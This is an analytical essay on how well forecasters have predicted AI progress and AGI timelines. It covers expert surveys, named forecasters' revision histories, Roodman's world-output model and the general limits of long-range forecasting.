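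The clearest recent results concern test scores. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) four questions about AI performance in 2025. Three were about standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%. In 2026 the Institute concluded that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

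Forecasters who expected fast progress made the opposite mistake. In April 2025, a non-profit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), its authors compared the scenario with what had happened so far:

| | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
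| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best programming score was 72% when they wrote the scenario, so it rose only about a fifth as much as they had predicted. They estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure depends heavily on the method. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

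In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. By then it had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. The prediction for the programming score was one of the least accurate, so leaving it out may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

A wider group of forecasters also erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a year-end score of 88% on the same programming test, higher than the actual 81%, but underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

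*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of the essay's eight main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fall behind. These grades do not establish when AGI will arrive.

### Why median dates drift

Newspapers often report that forecasters have pushed back their date for AGI. But a median date can move later even if the forecaster hasn't changed her mind. Suppose she thinks that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it is still absent after n years is 0.9^n, which reaches 50% when:

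n = ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) = 6.6 years

Her median is therefore always 6.6 years ahead.

| Start of year | Median arrival | Chance of arrival before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | mid-2026 | 65% |
| 2022 | mid-2028 | 57% |
| 2024 | mid-2030 | 47% |
| 2026 | mid-2032 | 34% |
| 2028 | mid-2034 | 19% |

Her median moves eight years later in eight years, although her belief about the yearly chance is the same in every row. A fairer test uses the probability of arrival by a fixed date, because rational revisions to a probability average out to zero, while revisions to a median need not. In 2020, she sees a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within the year, which would raise her probability for 2030 to 100%, and a 90% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 61.3%:

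0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 61.3% = 65%

The last column falls steadily only because the table assumes that AGI has not arrived. Any real comparison has the same problem, since people stop forecasting an event once it happens. To find out whether forecasters have changed their minds, we have to compare each new probability with the one their old forecast would imply, given that AGI has not arrived by then.

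Forecasters can be rational even if, as the old joke goes, they always say AI is twenty years away. Anyone who believes AI has a constant chance of about 3.4% a year of arriving will always put the median arrival date twenty years ahead. After sixty years without AI, though, that belief looks less plausible, because if it were true, the chance of waiting that long would have been only one in eight.

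### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers almost the same questions in several surveys since 2016. The researchers estimate when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey a year before. In a further survey, published in September 2026, the date was about 2042.

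The fourth column below converts each date into a chance of arrival by 2047, assuming a constant yearly chance. The last column shows what that chance would have been if researchers had kept the yearly chance implied by their 2016 answers.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead | Chance by 2047 | With the 2016 view unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 38% | 38% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 37% | 32% |
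| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 50% | 31% |
| 2026 | 2042 | 16 | 60% | 28% |

Assuming a constant yearly chance is rough but reasonable here. In 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which imply yearly chances of 2.6% and 2.8%.

The researchers clearly changed their minds after 2022, and by more than the dates alone suggest. The date by which they saw a 10% chance moved from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. This was a much bolder forecast, because 2027 was only four years away and 2025 had been nine, though the later date alone would give the opposite impression.

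Wording affects the answers even more than the year of the survey. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for all occupations being fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later than the date for all tasks. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so at least one set of answers can't be a considered forecast. The date for occupations had also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey.

For the same reason, results from different surveys do not form a single series. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a median date between 2040 and 2050 from a survey in 2012 and 2013. The 2016 survey's date of 2061 is later but not directly comparable, because Müller and Bostrom asked about an easier task, machines doing most jobs as well as a typical person, and some of their respondents came from AGI conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress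 in AI* (2022) notes that a 2019 follow-up to its survey also changed the definition, so many of the results cannot be compared.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the survey's questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones. The 2,778 respondents, up from 738, were a different group drawn from a wider range of conferences and journals, so some of the thirteen-year change could reflect who answered.

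On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system was about 2031 in December 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026. The median moved later by roughly as much time as had passed, as it would if the crowd thought the system had the same chance of arriving each year. Forecasters also join and leave, so even a steady median would not show that individuals kept the same view.

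### Two forecasters who kept records

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have unusually complete forecast histories. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the oldest dates are rough reconstructions from other forecasts.

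| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
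| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both forecasters tended to revise their dates in the same direction several times in a row. Kokotajlo moved his date earlier four times and then later four times, so six of his seven pairs of successive changes match in direction. If each change were a coin toss, at least that many matches would occur 6% of the time. For Lifland, five of six pairs match up to November 2025, which would occur 11% of the time by the same test. Together, the two results are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone, because the men work together and react to the same news.

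Drift accounts for part of the shift to later dates. In January 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2027, about two and a half years ahead. If he had assumed a constant yearly chance, the median would have moved one year later by January 2026. It moved almost three and a half years, so most of the shift came from a change in his views.

Many news reports made the change look bigger or simpler than it was. In April 2025, *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI to arrive. Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. *Introducing AI 2027*, published alongside the scenario, suggested thinking of it as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. Several newspapers later compared the most likely year with a new median and reported the difference as a delay.

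During 2026 both men moved their forecasts earlier again, although they mostly gave dates for narrower milestones. One is the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts it at November 2027.

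Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The revision followed an estimate by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR estimated that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

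Probabilities for a fixed date make these movements easier to interpret. In January 2025, Kokotajlo's median implied a chance of slightly over 50% that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog in the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo had just lowered this from 25% to 23%. Under a constant yearly chance, the passing of time would have reduced it from 57% to 32%, so time alone can account for most of the fall. That November, the project's forecasters gave between 35% and 65%, which was a real change of mind because time alone would have lowered his figure to 27%.

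Part of the apparent rise may still come from a new definition. Since August 2026, AI Futures Project forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention or a deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts were unclear on this point, and some forecasters already assumed this.

### Could they have seen it coming?

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people who already expect more capable AI systems should not wait to see one before they worry. Many people became much more worried about AI risk when they tried GPT-4, which is reasonable if GPT-4 surprised them. But if people can tell that the next system will probably raise their estimate of the risk a great deal, their present estimate is too low.

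As with the UN's odds of a population peak, the starting probability limits the chance of a large rise. Someone who now puts the risk at 5% should have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. Carlsmith suspects that people often accept an argument in the abstract but don't fully believe it until they have used the system it describes.

The same reasoning applies to dates. In 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI (a somewhat different milestone from AGI) slightly more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By July 2022 he had raised this to about 20%, after badly underestimating progress on two of the tests that surprised the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. By January 2026 his median for AGI was the start of 2035, which put the probability of AGI by 2036 above 50%. A well-calibrated forecaster who starts at 10% will reach 50% at most one time in five. Such a rise is uncommon, but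 it is not strong evidence of poor calibration, particularly because the milestones differ.

The revision of November 2026 is harder to judge. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, which had the fastest progress, had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model was wrong somewhere but can't yet say where.

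Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many of the latest changes look like "people fixing their failure to update previously". He writes that Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting faster internal progress for months, and nobody should have needed METR to confirm it. This is only partly fair, because a company's claims about itself are weaker evidence than an outside assessment. A forecaster could reasonably give them some weight and then add more once METR agreed. But the size of the November change suggests that the forecasters had given the companies' reports very little weight. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

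The new forecasts may also be an overreaction to one report about one company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. He finds that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. His finding and the report's could both be correct if Anthropic is moving faster than its rivals, or if research speeds up before the average task gets longer.

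### What can be scored so far

Only short-term questions have produced calibration results. The superforecasters missed badly on the mathematics medal, which they had given a 2.3% chance. But all four of the Institute's questions depended on how fast the same kind of AI system improved, so they are closer to one independent test than to four.

Ranges for the arrival of AGI or full automation can't be scored in the same way, because each forecaster has only one outcome per milestone. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave these 80% ranges for the automated coder:

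| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three ranges start within five months of each other but are about 3, 23 and 43 years wide. If there is no automated coder by May 2030, Kokotajlo's range will be wrong, while Lifland's might not be proved wrong for another forty years. If the automated coder arrives in 2028, all three ranges will contain it, and Kokotajlo's will score best by far because it is the narrowest.

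Intermediate milestones will provide more evidence. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. Anthropic has made a more dramatic prediction that can be checked sooner, that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. A researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research gave this about a 6% chance, on his own stricter definition, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He also complained that Anthropic had not defined its prediction precisely enough. A scoring rule cannot grade Anthropic's prediction without a precise definition and a stated probability.

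### Who gains from an early date

AI companies can use forecasts of early arrival to attract investors and staff, although these forecasts may also invite regulation. Safety organisations depend on donors and readers who think the problem is urgent, but they lose credibility if the alarm proves false. Academics usually risk less if they are too cautious along with their colleagues than if they are too bold on their own. Prominent sceptics have their own audiences, and some work on rival approaches that would benefit if current methods stalled.

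Showing that these motives change anyone's forecast is harder than listing them. In the old database, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. They might have been talking up their own field, but selection would explain the gap equally well, since people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it.

Discounting a group's forecasts for selection bias can itself cause errors. Lifland recalls that in 2021 he kept his dates late partly because he assumed people interested in AI safety were biased towards early ones. Over the next three years, he moved his median 25 years earlier. He attributes one later change, in mid-2024, partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He may have been learning from them or conforming to them, and his record doesn't show which.

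The superforecasters had no obvious stake in AI and underestimated progress even more than the specialists did, so their errors probably did not come from a wish to promote the technology. The AI Futures Project's record also does not fit a simple wish to alarm people, because the project published later dates throughout 2025, which made its own scenario look less urgent.

Incentives may have affected the presentation more than the numbers. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team wrote a scenario partly to reach and persuade a wide audience. A title with a single year is easier to remember than a range of decades, but it also led many readers to mistake the most likely year for a confident prediction.

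Anthropic and Redwood Research are closer to being a pair of forecasters with similar data but different incentives. Both worry about AI risk, but only Anthropic sells AI, and it gave the earlier date. Commercial optimism would produce this difference, but so could Anthropic's greater knowledge of its own unreleased systems. METR's report makes the second explanation more plausible than it seemed a year earlier.

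Forecasts can also pick up a company's bias through its data. One simple method that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used in August extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The time remaining is then:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months, or May 2028

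He chose the figure of two from sources whose estimates varied widely. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff put their average speed-up at four times. METR measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times in a trial, but thought this was too low because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part.

| Assumed speed-up today | Source | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
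| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | top of METR's range | May 2029 |

Using the staff survey instead of the trial makes the forecast date twenty months earlier. Any exaggeration by the staff could be unintentional. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

The forecasters saw a similar danger in their own work. Three different methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date in August, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. In a note to the same post, the team admits that they may have subconsciously chosen their assumptions to confirm what they already thought. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple model's output before he set his numbers for the full one.

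## What the population record can and cannot say about AI timelines

The UN's forecasts of world population have mostly come within a few per cent of later estimates. We can infer little about AI timelines from that record, because population forecasters have several advantages that AI forecasters mostly lack.

Population changes slowly. Most of the people in a twenty-year forecast are already alive when demographers make it. AI progress depends on investment, which companies can double or halve within a couple of years, and on new methods, which can change its pace even faster. (Data centres take years to build, so computing power is partly predictable over short periods.)

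Demographers also agree on what they are counting, even though their estimates of world population differ by about 1%. The target is less clear in AI forecasting, where researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two descriptions of nearly the same achievement.

Population forecasters can learn from some 200 countries, many of which went through the fall in fertility long before others, and errors in the country forecasts partly cancel in the world total. AGI forecasters have no earlier arrivals to study, and because they are predicting the date of a single event, there are no other errors to offset a mistake.

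Finally, censuses measure the same thing every ten years or so, but AI systems often reach the top score on a test within a few years, so forecasters have to switch to a new one.

### Levels and dates

AI forecasters usually predict a date, and population forecasts look much worse when we judge them by dates. The UN and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick disagree by about 13% on how high world population will peak, but by nearly three decades on when. The two kinds of error are roughly related as follows:

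error in the date = percentage error in the level / percentage growth per year

A forecast that is 2% too high reaches any given population about two years early if the population is growing by 1% a year, and ten years early if it is growing by 0.2% a year.

AI capabilities grow much faster than populations, so a mistake about the level required for AGI may shift the forecast date only a little, while a mistake about how the growth rate will change can shift it far more. Suppose AGI requires ten more doublings of some measure of capability, and the first takes six months. Each later doubling may take less time than the one before if AI speeds up AI research, or more time if the remaining problems are harder or investment slows.

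| Each doubling takes | First two doublings | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 11.4 months | 3.3 years |
| the same time | 12 months | 5 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 12.6 months | 8 years |

The fastest and slowest cases are only about five weeks apart after two doublings, but nearly five years apart at the end. Population growth also feeds back on itself, since children grow up and become parents, but that feedback takes a generation.

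Small errors in world population forecasts therefore give no reason to expect small errors in forecast dates for AI, and they don't show that current AI forecasts are too early or too late.

### Old assumptions and narrow ranges

Assumption drag spoiled some population forecasts, such as Japan's early forecasts of a recovery in fertility. AI forecasters could try to abandon old assumptions sooner, but it is hard to know at the time which ones no longer hold. Japan's institute stopped forecasting a recovery in 2006, just as one was beginning. In AI, "progress will stay on trend" and "human-level AI is decades away" are both old assumptions, and the population record gives no reason to favour either.

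Forecasters can decide in advance what would change their minds. In 1992, Japan's institute could have written that it would stop forecasting a rise if fertility was still falling five years later.

Another possible lesson is to widen ranges using past errors, which helped with Finnish fertility, but AGI forecasts have hardly any past errors to use. The predicted dates that have already proved wrong all concern the same event, and errors in forecasting next year's test scores may be a poor guide to errors in a date twenty years away.

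Past revisions offer a partial substitute. Suppose a forecaster's expected date typically moves by three years in each year, in either direction, and the moves are independent. Over the next four years, they will typically add up to:

3 × √4 = 6 years

If she expects her forecast to move that much, the standard deviation of her current range should be at least six years. This minimum assumes that future revisions will be about as large as past ones.

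### Roodman's model of world output

The record also suggests distrusting fitted curves, because a good fit to the past does not show when the pattern will end. One such curve, which builds on the 1960 population hyperbola, is used in the debate about AI.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI safety and has since become Coefficient Giving. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion, or 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. In simplified form, the model is:

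growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is output, s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productively, and δ is a constant rate of gain or loss, such as wear and tear. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant apart from the shocks. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and output can become infinite on a finite date. The 1960 population formula had a B of about 1. Roodman's estimate for output is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, ignoring the small effect of δ.

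The acceleration comes from ideas, which everyone can use at once. Doubling workers, machines and skills doubles output. If technology also doubles, output quadruples, and people have four times as much to reinvest.

The random shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions. Each one changes the size of the economy and therefore all later growth. In one of Roodman's simulated histories, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE. The actual series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

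In Roodman's fitted model, starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the 95% range for that median extends 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but the chance of avoiding it in the model is about 1 in 10^69. He takes this as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse, though he does not believe that output will become infinite. When he added natural resources that production uses up, simulated output soared and then crashed.

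### Growth since the 1960s

The model fits recent decades poorly. Without the shocks and δ, the time left before output becomes infinite is:

years left = 1 / (B × growth rate)

A median date 28 years after 2019 therefore implies that output was growing by 1 / (0.55 × 28) = 6.5% a year in 2019. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of only about 3.7% a year. The model infers the growth rate from the size of the economy, so it does not account for slower recent growth. With the same B and the actual growth rate, the calculation gives 1 / (0.55 × 0.037) = 49 years, or 2068.

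Roodman reports this weakness himself. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), actual output falls lower and lower in the model's predicted range from 1960 on, whereas in the nineteenth century it was far above the middle of the range. He thinks the recent slowdown could be permanent or a pause of about a century.

His date has also moved. Fitted only to data up to 2000, the model gives a median of 2031, then 31 years away. Fitted to data up to 2019, it gives a median of 2047, then 28 years away. This 16-year shift is as large as the margin he gives on either side of 2047. That margin covers only the imprecision in estimating the model's parameters, not future random shocks or the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

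For population, the delay is much longer. The same model fitted to population figures up to 2019 gives a median of 2175, a century and a half after the date in the 1960 paper.

Steady growth is a better guess for the near future than Roodman's accelerating curve. American output per person has grown by an average of about 1.7% a year since 1820, and the accelerating curve has been too high for decades. But there is a good objection to treating steady growth as a law. Roodman points out that standard economic models produce it only because their builders assume that technology or population grows at a constant rate. Anyone who rejects his curve and expects 2% or 3% growth forever is trusting a different fitted curve, and past steady growth cannot show when it will end either.

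### What the model adds to AI forecasting

AI forecasters mostly use the history of growth to argue that an economic explosion would continue an old pattern. *1960* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, plots the time the world economy took to double and finds a nearly straight line heading for zero in the early twenty-first century. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used the pattern in a series of essays to argue that this century could be the most important in history. His account relies on a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit and says he is far from confident.

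That loop no longer works as it did, because people now tend to have fewer children as they get richer. AI could restore it if AI systems could do research, because extra output would then pay for more of these systems, which would produce more ideas. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a new explosion.

This makes the model useful for thinking about what might follow advanced AI, but not for dating its arrival, because the model assumes that the loop is already working and so gives no date for when AI will restart it. The 2023 survey of AI researchers also produced a median of 2047, but the match with Roodman's date is a coincidence, since the researchers were dating a level of AI capability and Roodman's date is for infinite output.

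### Is the history really hyperbolic?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel argues that there is little evidence that growth accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. Much of his criticism concerns a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which influenced Roodman. As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also thinks that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of innovation in early growth, and that it may not predict acceleration if one estimates a key parameter from recent data.

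Changing a single early population figure can reverse the trend in growth. Common estimates put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, annual growth rose from 0.037% in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the population in the year 1 was actually 255 million, or 50% more, growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034%. The uncertainty guide that Roodman uses allows an error of 75% for that year.

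Roodman checked his result by raising all the early output figures, then lowering them all, which moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. That is reassuring about the date, but because he moved all the figures in the same direction each time, the check could not show the effect of an error in the year 1 figure alone.

Garfinkel thinks a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution explains the data at least as well as steady acceleration. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for years 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to settle much, but argued that a model with several separate growth rates has more parameters and so can more easily fit noise. He also thought such a model fitted the more reliable data since 1500 badly.

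In his own comment on the post, Roodman argued that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to output (a B of 1), but that any B above zero still leads to infinity. He was open to the idea that growth speeds up in occasional jumps, and thought it quite possible that all the jumps are behind us. A model with jumps also allows for another one. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps to a future economy that doubles in days or weeks, but he had only a few jumps to work with.

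Garfinkel's criticism of the ancient data seems right, and it weakens the case for a smooth acceleration over ten thousand years. Growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, so it could change greatly again, but neither version of history gives a reliable date for such a change.

### How few long-range forecasts anyone has scored

Forecasts from other fields don't fill the gap. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He also commissioned a study of old forecasts, but found it hard to learn much from the results.

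Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether it was right. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to score, and was about 3% too high on the UN's current estimate. But even precise forecasts can be hard to check. To judge a forecast that 400 cities would have over a million people in 2000, the researchers had to guess from two sources, neither of which had a figure for that year.

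Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody could test their calibration. Few of their forecasts could be compared with those of a simple method, and the forecasters had little reason to expect that anyone would check their accuracy. Muehlhauser adds that the studies could not show which methods improved accuracy, and that their results might not apply to the forecasts his own organisation made.

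The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts avoids many of these problems. It included questions up to 25 years ahead, but his 2005 book could report results mainly for the first five years. People often cite the study as evidence that expert forecasts more than five years ahead are no better than chance. Muehlhauser found that accuracy declined less than he had assumed.

In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, so the study is closer to population forecasting than to AI forecasting. The results also support a commenter's objection in *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a discussion of Muehlhauser's review, that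 whether long-range forecasting works depends on what one is forecasting.

### What an AI forecaster should record now

An AI forecaster can avoid many of these problems by recording the following on the day of publication:

1. A definition of the event that would let a stranger decide whether it has happened, with a data source, a substitute in case that source disappears, and a named person to settle doubtful cases.
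2. The probability that the event will happen by each of several fixed dates, and the probability that it will never happen. A median alone leaves most of the forecast unstated.
3. Any conditions, such as no government slowdown, and the probability that they will hold.
4. Probabilities for intermediate milestones over the next one to five years, with a commitment to score all of them, including those that later seem unimportant.
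5. The forecast of a simple rule, such as a constant yearly chance or a continuation of the latest trend.
6. The data, code and assumptions, so that others can later rerun the old model on new data and separate new evidence from changes of method.
7. The evidence that would make the forecaster abandon each main assumption.
8. The forecaster's financial and professional interests, the scoring rule, and the name of someone else who will do the scoring.

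Evidence about a forecast accumulates before the predicted event happens. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year and another gives it 30%. The first gives a probability of 0.9³ = 73% to AGI not arriving within three years, and the second gives 0.7³ = 34%. Three years without AGI would favour the first forecaster by about two to one, while its arrival in the first year would favour the second by three to one.

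At each update, the forecaster should also write down what the old forecast now implies. Suppose she gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. If 2027 ends without AGI, her old forecast implies a new probability for 2030 of:

(50 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 37.5%

If she then publishes 45%, her probability appears to have fallen by 5 points, but she has become 7.5 points more confident that AGI will arrive by 2030.
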